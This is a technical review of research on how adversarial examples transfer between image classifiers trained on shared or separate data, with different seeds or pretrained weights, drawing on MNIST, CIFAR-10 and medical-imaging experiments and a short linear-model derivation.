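Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, split the 60,000 training images of MNIST into two halves of 30,000. They trained two fully connected networks with two hidden layers of 100 units each, one on each half, and a third with hidden layers of 123 and 456 units on the first half. Each network classified its own training images without error and misclassified 2.0–2.1% of the test images.

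The attack was of the minimum-distance kind. For a test image x and a wrong label l, it searched for a perturbation r that minimised

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

The constant c sets the weight on the perturbation's size, and Szegedy and colleagues adjusted it to find a small perturbation that still produced the label l. The perturbations averaged about 0.06 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, measured as the square root of the mean squared change per pixel. Every example fooled its source network, so transfer rate and transferred error are equal here.

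In a second test, they kept the direction of each perturbation but increased its size from 0.06 to 0.1. They call this a 40% increase, but it is about two-thirds.

| Source | Target | Training images | Target's error, size about 0.06 | Target's error, size 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, first half | Narrow, second half | Disjoint | 5.9% | 43% |
| Narrow, second half | Narrow, first half | Disjoint | 8.2% | 27% |
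| Narrow, first half | Wide, first half | Same | 26.2% | 98% |
| Wide, first half | Narrow, first half | Same | 6.25% | 96% |
| Narrow, second half | Wide, first half | Disjoint | 8.2% | 50% |
| Wide, first half | Narrow, second half | Disjoint | 5.1% | 22% |
| Gaussian noise | All three | – | 2.2–2.6% | 2.6–2.8% |

Between the two narrow networks, the smallest perturbations transferred only slightly better than noise. When enlarged, they caused error rates of 43% and 27%, while noise of the same size caused less than 3%. The perturbation directions were therefore harmful even to a network that had seen none of the source network's training images. Most of the original perturbations were too small to show this, as expected from a minimum-distance attack.

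Small perturbations are also a poor way to compare pairs of networks. The narrow and wide networks trained on the first half gave 26.2% in one direction and 6.25% in the other, which is no higher than some of the disjoint-data results. With perturbations of size 0.1, the two directions gave 98% and 96%.

Another of their experiments showed a similar imbalance between two networks trained on the same data, one with hidden layers of 100 units and the other with layers of 200. Examples made for the smaller network caused a 6.6% error rate on the larger one, compared with 20.3% in the other direction. In both pairs trained on the same data, examples transferred better from the network that needed slightly larger perturbations to be fooled.

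### Five disjoint subsets of MNIST

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, repeated the test with more pairs of models and five learning methods. They split 50,000 MNIST training images into five disjoint subsets of 10,000 and used each method to train one model per subset, 25 in all. They then perturbed the 10,000 test images against each model and tested the perturbed images on the other four models trained with the same method.

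The methods differ in how they classify an image, so they also needed different attacks:

- The neural network had four convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. The attack was FGSM with a budget of 0.3.
- Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the pixels for each digit and turns the sums into probabilities. The attack was again FGSM at 0.3.
- A support vector machine also uses weighted sums, but training places each boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. The attack moved the image against the weights of its true class, by a Euclidean length of 1.5.
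- A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about single pixels. The attack found a nearby branch ending in another label and changed only the pixels on the path to it.
- A nearest-neighbour classifier gives an image the label of the most similar training image. It has no gradient, so Papernot and colleagues applied FGSM to a smoothed version.

The attacks were tuned until nearly every example fooled the model it was made on. For logistic regression, more than 94% of the examples then fooled each of the other models. For neural networks, the lowest rate among the 20 combinations of source and target models was 49%. Support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers also misclassified each other's examples, but with a wider gap between a model's error rate on its own examples and its error rate on the others'.

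Papernot and colleagues suggest that wide margins may protect support vector machines, and that trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers may benefit from having no gradients. For support vector machines and trees, a simpler explanation is that the attacks changed the inputs less. An FGSM perturbation of 0.3 on all 784 pixels has a Euclidean length of up to 8.4, more than five times the 1.5 used on the support vector machines. When the team later matched the average change across methods, they had to raise the support vector machine's setting to 5 to match FGSM at 0.25. The tree attack made even smaller changes. Only the nearest-neighbour classifiers were attacked with the same FGSM perturbation size as the networks, so only their lower transfer rate is evidence of a difference between methods.

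A budget of 0.3 is large enough to turn a black background dark grey, and it is three times the size of the enlarged perturbations used by Szegedy and colleagues. But noise alone does not explain the rates of 49% and 94%. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments, Gaussian noise of size 0.3 caused errors of only 4–5% in fully connected networks that made no errors on the clean images. It raised the error of a lightly regularised linear classifier, similar to logistic regression, from 6.7% to 15.6%. The high rates show that disjoint training data offer little protection against a strong attack on a simple task, but they cannot be extrapolated to the budgets usual for photographs.

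Summers and Dinneen found that linear models make the same predictions whatever the seed, so two logistic regression models trained on different subsets differ almost entirely because of their data. Nearly all the adversarial examples still transferred between them. Changing the data did reduce transfer between nearest-neighbour classifiers, which have no random training. Neural networks trained on different subsets also differed in their random choices, so the transfer rates don't separate the effect of the data from the effect of those choices.

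### The missing comparison

To measure what sharing data contributes, an experimenter has to change the data and nothing else. This takes two disjoint samples of equal size, D₁ and D₂, and three networks of one architecture. The target learns from D₁. One source also learns from D₁, with a new seed, and the other learns from D₂, also with a new seed. Both sources then attack the same test images with the same method and budget:

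effect of sharing data = transfer from the D₁ source − transfer from the D₂ source

If the two rates are equal, the particular training images do not affect transfer. If transfer from the D₂ source is no better than noise, the shared weakness came entirely from those images. The experimenter would repeat this over many splits and seeds, since a single network can be unusually easy or hard to fool. Another source, trained on D₂ from the target's own initial weights, would show whether initialization matters too.

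Neither MNIST experiment included the D₁ source. Papernot and colleagues trained one model of each kind on each subset, so they had no seed-only pair. Seed-only results from networks trained on the full collection cannot substitute for one, because the amount of data also affects the results. A network trained on fewer images is usually less accurate, and two small samples differ more from each other by chance than two large ones. They also trained a network of the same design on all 50,000 images. At a budget of 0.25, it misclassified at most 38% of the examples from any of the five methods, including those computed on a neural network. With 10,000 images and a budget of 0.3, nearly every example fooled its source. Both the budget and the amount of data changed, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to either one.

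The effect of the source's sample size depends on the classifier. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) trained sources and targets to tell handwritten eights from nines, using separate sets of 5,900 images each. It repeated this ten times and limited the Euclidean length of the perturbation. Sources with strong regularisation, which keeps the learned function smooth, transferred better than weakly regularised ones of the same type. The strongly regularised sources caused similar errors when trained on only a fifth as many images. Every pair had disjoint data, so the experiment does not measure the effect of sharing data either.

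The results of Szegedy and colleagues include a close substitute for the missing comparison. They tested adversarial examples from two narrow networks on a wide network. The narrow networks had the same architecture, the same number of training images and almost the same accuracy. At size 0.1, examples from the narrow network that shared the wide one's training images caused an error of 98%, compared with 50% for examples from the narrow network trained on the other half of the images. At the smaller size, the errors were 26.2% and 8.2%. Training the source on different data thus roughly halved the transfer at the larger size, although this rests on one network of each kind and the target had different layer widths from the sources.

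More recent studies of separately trained copies often use the same training data for each copy. The ten CIFAR-10 networks in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) differ only in seed. The source and target in one test of a file-type classifier in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) also differ only in seed. Attacks transferred in both cases, but neither experiment shows how the training data affects transfer.

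### The comparison on medical images

In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) compared transfer between networks trained on the same data with transfer between networks trained on separate data, using equal sample sizes. The networks detected diabetic eye disease in retina photographs, 14 conditions in chest X-rays, and the spread of breast cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes. They split each dataset in half, dividing the retina images and X-rays by patient so that no patient appeared in both halves. Each half held about 39,000 retina images, 43,000 X-rays or 147,000 microscope images.

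The team trained the target network on one half of the training data. They trained one source network on the same half with different starting weights, another on the other half, and a third on only half of that other half. They repeated this for two common image networks, Inception v3 and DenseNet-121, and attacked with FGSM and 20-step PGD. They limited the change to each pixel to 1% of the brightness range, or about 2.5 of 255 levels, because changes of that size remained hard to see.

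They measured performance by AUC, the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A successful attack can push the AUC below 0.5 by making diseased images look healthy and healthy ones look diseased. Each figure in the table is an average over the two attacks and the two target architectures.

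| Source | Retina | Chest X-ray | Lymph node |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same architecture, target's images | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same architecture, other half | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same architecture, half of the other half | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Other architecture, target's images | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Other architecture, other half | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

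On retina images, attacks from a source network trained on the target's own training images lowered the target's AUC by 0.42, and attacks from one trained on the other half of the data lowered it by 0.30, or 71% as much. The disjoint-data attacks were 70% as damaging on X-rays and 43% as damaging on lymph node images. As a control, Bortsova and colleagues randomly shuffled the pixels of each perturbation, which kept its size but destroyed its pattern. The shuffled perturbations lowered the AUC by at most 0.01, so almost all of the damage came from the pattern.

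A substantial part of the weakness therefore did not depend on the particular images. The size of the part that did varied a good deal between tasks, and the reason is not clear from the experiment. There was also only one source network for each architecture and training set, so some of the variation may come from individual networks.

On retina images, halving the source network's training data had an even larger effect than replacing it. The damage fell from 0.30 to 0.11. On X-rays it fell only from 0.19 to 0.16, and on lymph node images it rose slightly. Comparing disjoint-data pairs with seed-only pairs trained on more images could therefore greatly overstate the importance of sharing data on one task but be nearly right on another.

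On retina images, changing the architecture while keeping the target's training images reduced transfer about as much as changing the data did, and on the other two tasks it reduced transfer more. On X-rays, adversarial examples from a different architecture trained on the target's images caused a loss of 0.11, compared with 0.19 for examples from the same architecture trained on other patients.

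### Varying the overlap

Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, tested how transfer changes with the amount of training data the two networks share. They used four image collections and gave the source and target networks the same architecture and the same number of training images, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% were shared. They also varied how many classes the two networks had in common, since a real attacker may not know which labels the target uses. For every combination, they trained new networks, ran the experiment five times and averaged the results.

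They measured success by the drop in the target's accuracy. The table gives the correlation between this drop and the fraction of data shared, where 1 means a perfect linear increase, 0 means no linear relation, and −1 means a perfect linear decrease.

| Image collection | Architecture | Correlation of success with shared data |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | ResNet-18 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | −0.43 |
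| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | Wide ResNet-50 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet (100 classes) | ResNet-18 | 0.82 |

On the two datasets with 100 classes, attackers who shared more training data with the target did consistently better. On CIFAR-10, attackers who shared more data did worse, and attacks succeeded more often with no shared images than with identical training sets. Richards and colleagues had no explanation for this reversal.

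These correlations are weaker evidence about the training images than the medical comparison. They pool results from networks with different sets of classes, and a correlation measures how regular a trend is, not how large. The missing comparison needs pairs of networks that share all their classes and have either identical training images, so that only the seed differs, or no training images in common. The pooled correlations include such pairs but do not separate them.

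The attack was also unusually strong, with 1,000 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.3. If brightness was scaled from 0 to 1, that budget would be about 77 of 255 levels, nearly ten times the usual 8. With changes that large, part of the drop in accuracy may come from distortion alone.

Richards and colleagues traced much of the irregularity to differences between the classes the two networks had learned. An attack can succeed on the source by pushing an image towards a similar class, such as another breed of dog, that the target has never learned. They therefore designed a version of PGD that, at each step, hides a random selection of the source's classes and computes a perturbation, repeats this 100 times, and averages the results. With this attack, the number of shared classes hardly mattered, and success on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet rose steadily with the amount of shared data. As in the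 medical results, shared training images helped the attacker but were not necessary.

### Networks that share a pretrained start

Two networks that learn a task from disjoint images can still share earlier training if both start from the same pretrained weights. Many image networks start from pretrained weights, often from training on ImageNet.

Bortsova and colleagues found that pretraining can greatly increase transfer. When the source and target were trained on the same half of the retina images, the attack lowered the target's AUC from 0.86 to 0.44 for randomly initialized networks and from 0.94 to 0.00 for pretrained ones. An AUC of 0.00 means that the target ranked practically every healthy image as more diseased than every diseased one. Pretraining also increased transfer on X-rays but reduced it on lymph node images, where it had not improved performance on unaltered images.

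Identical starting weights only partly explain why pretraining increases transfer. Inception v3 and DenseNet-121 cannot start from the same weights, yet pretraining also increased transfer between them on retina images. The target's AUC under attack fell to 0.24 with pretraining, compared with 0.55 without it. Bortsova and colleagues think that pretrained networks keep some features learned from ImageNet, and that networks that gain more from pretraining keep more of these features.

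In another test, adversarial examples still transferred between pretrained networks that shared no medical images. The target was trained on about 3,900 retina images and the source on about 39,000 images of other patients. With pretraining, the attack lowered the target's AUC from 0.88 to 0.13. With random initialization, it lowered the AUC only from 0.61 to 0.60. The randomly initialized target had little performance to lose, so this comparison exaggerates the effect of pretraining. But the drop with pretraining shows that training two pretrained networks on separate data for the final task does not make them independent.

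*Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) attacked networks that find and label objects in photographs, and reported strong transfer between networks with the same architecture but different training data. In its main test, however, one detector learned from the 2007 images of the PascalVOC collection and the other from the 2007 and 2012 images together. This overlap limits what one can conclude about networks that share no training data. The paper measured performance by mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for finding objects and naming them correctly.

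Attacks made on a detector trained on both 2007 and 2012 images lowered the 2007 detector's score from 58.7 to 13.1, while attacks made on the 2007 detector itself lowered it to 3.6. Xie and colleagues also trained a detector on 2012 images alone. Its attacks lowered the 2007 detector's score from 58.7 to 30.4, and the 2007 detector's attacks lowered its score from 56.0 to 25.4. The 2012 detector's attacks thus reduced the 2007 detector's score about half as much as that detector's own attacks did, and those from the detector trained on both years reduced it 83% as much. The detector trained on both years had also seen more images, so this difference does not measure the effect of overlap alone. Perturbations with their rows and columns shuffled barely lowered the scores.

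The paired detectors probably shared their starting weights and the ImageNet images used to train those weights, even where they had no PascalVOC image in common. They were Faster R-CNN detectors, and the standard training recipe, set out in *Faster R-CNN* (2015), starts from a network already trained on ImageNet. Training then adjusts all layers of the smaller version, which Xie and colleagues used in the disjoint test. In the larger version it leaves the earliest layers fixed, so two detectors that start from the same weights have identical first layers.

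The same caution applies to the effect of architecture. When Xie and colleagues tried attacks from the smaller 2007 detector on the larger one trained on the same images, the score fell only from 69.1 to 66.0. Transfer was much stronger between detectors with the same architecture and different PascalVOC images than between detectors with the same images and different architectures. But only detectors with the same architecture could start from the same pretrained weights. Distinguishing the effect of architecture from that of shared weights would require pretraining each detector separately.

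## Do the same images fail on every retrained copy?

The same images largely do fail on every copy, at least when the adversarial example made from each image is fixed. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) tested 10,000 adversarial examples on 100 retrained copies of a CIFAR-10 network, and most fooled either nearly all of the copies or nearly none. But which examples succeeded depended heavily on the network used to compute them, so the images alone do not determine which attacks transfer.

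### What an average rate can hide

Suppose that adversarial examples computed on one network fool its retrained copies 36% of the time. Each example could fool a different third or so of the copies, or about a third of the examples could fool every copy while the rest fool none. In the first case, whether an example fools a given copy depends on chance differences in that copy's training. In the second, the copy's seed makes no difference, so the cause must be the example itself or something all the copies share, such as their training data.

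Most studies publish only the average. To tell the two cases apart, one needs the share of copies that each example fools, and how much this share varies between examples. Let m be its mean and s its standard deviation. With 100 copies and a mean of 0.36, s would be about 0.05 if every example had the same independent chance of fooling each copy. It would be 0.48 if every example fooled all or none. The two numbers also give the chance that an example fools a second copy once it has fooled a first:

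P[second copy errs, given that the first errs] = m + s²/m

This is about 36% in the first case and 100% in the second.

### One source network and 100 copies

Katzir and Elovici assumed the attacker knew everything about the target except its weights. The source and target networks had the same architecture, training algorithm and training data, and differed only in their starting weights. On MNIST, they trained one convolutional network as the source and 100 as targets, then computed 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 test images. On CIFAR-10, they used VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, and computed 100 adversarial examples from each of 100 images.

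The attack was a version of HopSkipJump, a minimum-distance method. It begins with the original image and a second image from another class, and searches the line between them for the point where the source's label changes. There it finds the direction perpendicular to the decision boundary, takes a small step that way and repeats the search from the new point. The original method estimates this direction by querying the network many times, but Katzir and Elovici had full access to the source, so they calculated it from the gradient. They chose HopSkipJump because it can produce many different perturbations of one image, all very close to the source's boundary.

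Transfer counted as targeted when the copy gave the same wrong label as the source. The last three rows of the table follow from the published figures.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean untargeted transfer | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| Mean targeted transfer | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Standard deviation among examples from one image (average) | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Standard deviation among all examples | 0.18 | 0.45 |
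| The same, if all examples were equally likely to fool each copy | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| The same, if every example fooled all copies or none | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Chance of fooling a second copy after fooling a first | 49% | 92% |

The CIFAR-10 result is close to the all-or-none case. A standard deviation of 0.45 is possible only if at least about two-thirds of the examples fooled either fewer than 10 or more than 90 of the 100 copies. Near-perfect transfer must have been common, because the mean and standard deviation can both be right only if some examples fooled at least 92 copies. Perfect transfer may still have been extremely rare, as Katzir and Elovici emphasise.

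On MNIST, transfer was rarer and less uniform. An example that had fooled one copy fooled another about half the time, which is six times the average rate. Very few images reached an average untargeted rate of 0.8, and none had a targeted rate above 0.6.

The choice of image mattered more than the choice of perturbation. On MNIST, the 100 examples made from one image had almost identical rates, and differences among them account for only about 1% of the total variance. On CIFAR-10, differences among examples made from the same image account for about a fifth of the variance or somewhat more. For some CIFAR-10 images, the rates were typically high but varied widely between perturbations. Katzir and Elovici infer that different perturbations of one image fool different sets of copies. Their plot shows only how many copies each perturbation fooled, so we can tell that the sets differ in size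 but not how much they overlap.

### Changing the source network

An example might fool nearly every copy either because the image is easy to push across the boundary in any network trained this way, or because the source's boundary happens to lie unusually far from that image. A minimum-distance attack stops just beyond the source's boundary, so if most copies' boundaries are closer to the image, the example has already crossed those too. If the source's boundary is unusually close, the example stops short of the others and fools almost none of them. Whether the source's boundary is unusually far or unusually close, the copies would respond alike because of an accident in the source's training.

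Katzir and Elovici's third experiment helps separate these explanations. They trained two VGG-19 sources with different starting weights and attacked the same 100 CIFAR-10 images on both, using identical attack settings for each pair of examples. They tried both sets on 100 target networks and recorded how often the two examples in a pair had the same outcome. Agreement was 80% for untargeted transfer and 82% for targeted transfer. When they removed the examples that had fooled no target network, agreement fell to 27% and 14%.

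It fell so far because most of the agreement consisted of shared failures to transfer. Suppose that each comparison is one pair of examples tried on one target, and that the removed comparisons, a fraction z of the total, are those where both examples failed. Every removed comparison counts as an agreement, so for untargeted transfer

0.80 = z + 0.27 × (1 − z)

and z is about 73%. In every 100 comparisons, both examples failed in 73, both succeeded in 7, and only one succeeded in 20. The 27% is 7 out of the remaining 27. For targeted transfer the corresponding numbers are 79, 3 and 18.

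The source's seed therefore had a large influence, as Katzir and Elovici concluded, but the 27% agreement understates how related the two sources were. By this reconstruction, examples from each source succeeded about 17% of the time on average. If the outcomes had been independent, both would have succeeded in only 3% of comparisons, and agreement after the removal would have been about 10% instead of 27%. When one source's example succeeded, the other's also succeeded about 43% of the time, so something about the image or the target must have mattered regardless of which source computed the example.

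These numbers are approximate. The 17% average is about half the 36% in the previous experiment, perhaps because Katzir and Elovici sampled new images, but they may also have counted differently. Still, copies gave the same result much more often for one fixed example than for two examples computed from the same image on different sources. For this attack, the source's seed seems to matter more than the target's.

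### Can an attacker predict which examples will transfer?

Katzir and Elovici concluded that predicting whether a particular example will fool a particular target is practically impossible without access to the target's weights. They consider transfer a much smaller threat than commonly believed, because many attackers cannot risk failure. They argue that someone trying to get past face recognition at an airport would not accept even an 80% chance of success. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) still cites the finding that reliable prediction is nearly impossible.

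The conclusion holds only if prediction means certainty, because the experiment's own data show that an attacker can estimate the probability of success. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who tried each example on one extra copy and kept only those that fooled it would raise the chance of success on the next copy from 36% to about 92%, and on MNIST from 8% to about 49%. An attacker who knows the target's architecture and training data, as the experiment assumed, can train such a copy.

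Their choice of attack also made transfer less likely. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, tried two other minimum-distance attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that the examples hardly transferred between networks. They did not even transfer to the source network as it was 20 passes earlier in its 100-pass training. Such failures show that boundaries shift slightly, even within one training run, but reveal little about whether two networks share a weakness to larger perturbations. Pushing examples further past the boundary does not guarantee transfer either. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) tested commercial image-recognition services and found that widening the gap between the wrong label's score and the runner-up's often failed to help. In tests by Kurakin and colleagues, the attack that was strongest on the source network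 transferred worst, even though its perturbation budget was fixed.

Knowing less about the target made transfer harder to predict. In a fourth experiment, Katzir and Elovici tried their MNIST examples on 100 random forests, which classify by a vote among many decision trees. The mean transfer rate was 0.74, compared with 0.08 for the neural networks, but an example's rate on the neural networks had a correlation of only 0.24 with its rate on the forests. They did not compare the examples with random noise, so part of the 0.74 may reflect a general weakness of random forests to altered digits.

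Elovici later helped to develop a method of prediction. Levy, Elovici and Mirsky (2022), in *Transferability Ranking of Adversarial Examples*, define an example's expected transferability as the probability that it fools a network drawn at random from all those that fit what the attacker knows about the target. The attacker estimates it by training a few substitute networks in addition to the source:

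score(x′) = average over the substitutes of [1 − probability given to the true label]

The score uses probabilities because counting the fooled substitutes would leave too many ties. With three substitutes, the count could take only four values.

One test used ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet that differed only in their starting weights. PGD with a perturbation budget of 1/255 fooled the source network on 98% of images and another copy on about 20%. Across the study's tests, ranking the examples with three substitute models and using the highest-ranked ones raised the success rate by up to 80% compared with choosing at random.

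An expanded version, *Ranking the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022), used substitutes with different architectures from the target's, except for some vision transformers of another size. Its CIFAR-10 results include pairs with the same source and target architecture. The table gives the target's error under PGD at a budget of 1/255, counting only images classified correctly before the attack.

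| Architecture of source and target | All examples | Top-ranked 20% | Top-ranked 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 25% | 70% | 89% |
| DenseNet-121 | 51% | 90% | 98% |
| Swin transformer | 53% | 93% | 99% |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 64% | 97% | 99% |
| Vision transformer | 77% | 96% | 98% |

Although the substitutes had different designs and separate random choices, they could be used to identify examples that would fool the target. Those examples must therefore succeed because of something common to several kinds of network trained on the same images. This counts against the view that success depends mostly on the target's seed.

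Rankings based on the source network alone helped the attacker much less. Levy and colleagues also ranked images by the source's confidence in the clean image and by how much random noise reduced that confidence. These rankings were useful in only 45 of 100 combinations of networks and datasets, and only for choosing the single best example. So Katzir and Elovici were right to distrust a test on one laboratory network, but using three more networks made a large difference.

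Ranking helps most when the attacker can choose the image. Levy and colleagues also computed 27 PGD perturbations of the same image, varying the starting point, step size and number of steps, and picked the one with the highest score. This helped less than ranking images did, which fits the finding on MNIST that perturbations of the same image mostly succeed or fail together.

### Images that are easy to attack on many networks

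Some images lie close to a decision boundary in many networks, which probably explains part of the variation. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Özbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) reports attacks on about 19,000 ImageNet images using seven architectures. PGD's average transfer rate from a smaller vision transformer to a larger one was 67%, but the rate ranged from 62% to 74% across repeated random draws of 1,000 images, with the same networks and attack. It can vary even more in an experiment with only 100 images, like Katzir and Elovici's CIFAR-10 test.

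Özbulak and colleagues also used random noise and contrast changes, without any attack, to separate fragile images from hard ones. The two groups were about equal in size. Between the same two transformers, PGD examples transferred for 81% of the fragile images and 53% of the hard ones. With Carlini and Wagner's minimum-distance attack, the rates were 38% and 15%, so the choice of image made a larger relative difference when the perturbations were small. Across all seven architectures, images that needed larger perturbations transferred less often, with a correlation of about −0.6 to −0.7.

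These networks were not retrained copies of each other, so the figures do not measure the effect of changing the seed. They do suggest that the same images fail repeatedly because an image that a slight disturbance can push into the wrong class on one network is often close to the decision boundary on others too. But more than half of the hard images also transferred under PGD, so fragility to ordinary noise is only part of the explanation.

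### The same mistake or a different one?

Two copies can fail on the same image but give it different wrong labels. In Katzir and Elovici's experiments, the copy gave the same wrong label as the source in 64% of successful transfers on CIFAR-10 (0.23 out of 0.36) and in 25% on MNIST. Picking at random among the nine wrong labels would produce a match 11% of the time.

Waseda and colleagues studied this on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. For each architecture they trained three networks, two of which started from identical weights and differed only in the order of the data or in dropout. They attacked 2,000 images with ten-step PGD and with a single-step method similar to FGSM, limiting the Euclidean length of the perturbation. They considered only adversarial examples that fooled the source network and came from images that both the source and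 the target classified correctly. The target could then classify each example correctly, make the same mistake as the source, or make a different mistake.

When the target made an error, it was usually the same mistake the source made. Targets that erred more often also made the source's mistake more often, with a correlation above 0.99 across targets. But on STL-10, targeted single-step examples caused a different mistake about 20% of the time, even when the two networks had the same architecture and starting weights. Larger perturbations caused more shared mistakes, but the rate of different mistakes stayed about the same or rose.

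When classes resemble each other, two networks can make different but related mistakes. Waseda and colleagues repeated the test on photographs of 100 aircraft variants. After untargeted single-step attacks, the source and target networks often predicted different variants from the same manufacturer. Attacks targeting a random variant produced the same mistake in only 6–10% of the cases where examples made on a ResNet-18 fooled a VGG-16, though chance would give about 1%.

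Waseda and colleagues attribute both shared and differing mistakes to non-robust features, patterns that help predict a label but that a small perturbation can reverse. An adversarial example might contain a pattern typical of dogs and another typical of frogs. Two networks make the same mistake if both give more weight to the dog pattern, and different mistakes if one gives more weight to the dog pattern and the other to the frog pattern.

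To test this, they attacked two networks at once. For every training image they chose two wrong labels at random, and searched for one perturbation that would make the first network give label t₁ and the second give label t₂:

minimise L(F₁(x′), t₁) + L(F₂(x′), t₂), keeping x′ within the budget

With two networks that had the same starting weights, this worked for 92% of CIFAR-10 images on ResNet-18s and 99% on VGG-16s. They then relabelled all the perturbed images, first with t₁ and then with t₂, and trained new networks on each version. Because the labels were random, only the perturbations could help predict them. If the new networks still classified ordinary, correctly labelled test images better than chance, they must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for ordinary images.

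| Networks attacked (same starting weights) | Labels used for training | Test accuracy of a new ResNet-18 | Test accuracy of a new VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet-18s | t₁ | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| Two ResNet-18s | t₂ | 59.2% | 58.9% |
| Two VGG-16s | t₁ | 63.5% | 68.8% |
| Two VGG-16s | t₂ | 11.0% | 73.1% |

One of the eight training runs barely exceeded the 10% accuracy expected by chance, but the other architecture reached 73.1% on the same images and labels, so the images did contain a useful pattern. One perturbed image can therefore contain real evidence for two wrong classes, and two networks that differ only in how their training went can respond to different parts of that evidence.

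They also give a mathematical example in which an attack fools only one of two accurate classifiers, because the two give different weights to the same real patterns in the data. An input has d features, each equal to the label y (+1 or −1) times a small number η, plus random noise. Classifier A gives the features weights proportional to 1, 2, …, d, and classifier B uses the same weights in reverse order. With 1,000 features and η of about 0.11, both are over 99% accurate. An attacker then reverses the signal in the first half of the features, changing each by 2η. Classifier A relies mostly on the second half, so it is still right more than 90% of the time, while B is right less than 10% of the time.

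The relabelling experiment shows that different mistakes can arise in this way. It does not show how often they arise when an attacker computes an example on one network and tries it on another, because Waseda and colleagues built these perturbations to make two known networks respond differently. They also leave open whether other mechanisms contribute.

Another test supports their explanation more directly. If different mistakes come from patterns that only some networks use, an attack computed on several networks together should favour the patterns they share. Waseda and colleagues made targeted PGD examples for 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, first on a ResNet-18 alone and then on the ResNet-18 and a DenseNet-121 together, and tried both sets on a VGG-16. Adding the DenseNet-121 raised shared mistakes from 426 to 842 and lowered different mistakes from 250 to 216. It also raised the number of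 examples that failed to fool the ResNet-18 from 414 to 1,988.

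## How alike are the gradients and decision boundaries of two training runs?

Attacks can transfer between two separately trained networks even when their gradients are not identical. If the cosine between their loss gradients is 0.5, a perturbation computed on one network has to be about twice as long as the shortest perturbation that fools the other, and a fixed-budget attack often allows that length. On handwritten digits, the decision boundaries of two networks lie much closer to each other than to the images. On CIFAR-10, two ResNet-18s with different seeds assign the same label to about 84% of the points on planes drawn through three photographs. Their internal activations differ much more, so attacks that alter the activations directly mostly fail on a second network.

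### Two linear classifiers trained on different samples

Logistic regression is the easiest case to analyse. With two classes, it classifies an image by the sign of a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. Its loss gradient is parallel to the weight vector at every image, so comparing two classifiers' gradients means comparing their weights.

Goodfellow's *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) shows the weights of two logistic regressions trained to tell 3s from 7s on different subsets of MNIST. The weights are similar, so the two classifiers have similar adversarial examples. In an earlier test by Goodfellow and colleagues, FGSM with a max-norm budget of 0.25 raised a logistic regression's error rate on 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM is the most damaging attack possible on a linear classifier within a given max-norm budget.

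A short calculation shows how similar the weights should be. Suppose two classifiers learn from disjoint samples of n images with d pixels each. Split their weight vectors into a common part and an error:

w₁ = w + e₁ and w₂ = w + e₂

The common part w is what the training method would learn from unlimited data. The errors e₁ and e₂ come from accidents of each sample. If the error in each weight has variance σ²/n, each error vector has an expected squared length of dσ²/n. The samples are independent, so with many pixels the products e₁·e₂, w·e₁ and w·e₂ nearly cancel out. This leaves

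w₁·w₂ ≈ |w|², while |w₁|² ≈ |w₂|² ≈ |w|² + dσ²/n

and therefore

cosine = w₁·w₂ ÷ (|w₁||w₂|) ≈ |w|² ÷ (|w|² + dσ²/n)

Now let s be the second classifier's score for an image, with the boundary at a score of zero. The shortest perturbation that reaches this boundary moves straight against w₂ and has length s/|w₂|. A perturbation of length t against w₁ lowers the score by only t|w₂| × cosine. To reach the boundary it needs the length

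t = (s/|w₂|) ÷ cosine

The next table sets |w|² to 1. Each row has four times as many training images as the one above.

| dσ²/n | Cosine between the classifiers | Length needed, relative to the target's own minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 5 times |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.25 times |
| 0.0625 | 0.94 | 1.06 times |

Random noise does far worse than any of these. In 784 dimensions, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, a random direction typically has a cosine with the weights of about 0.04 in absolute value, so the noise would need to be about 28 times as long as the minimum perturbation. Even when two classifiers have a cosine of only 0.2, an adversarial example made for one is much more effective against the other than random noise is. The derivation uses Euclidean length, but a max-norm attack loses about the same share of its effect if the weights roughly follow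 a normal distribution.

By the same calculation, if the two boundaries are equally far from the image and the cosine is 0.5, a minimum-distance attack covers only half the distance it needs to fool the target. Lengthening the perturbation without changing its direction should restore transfer, as Szegedy and colleagues found with MNIST digits.

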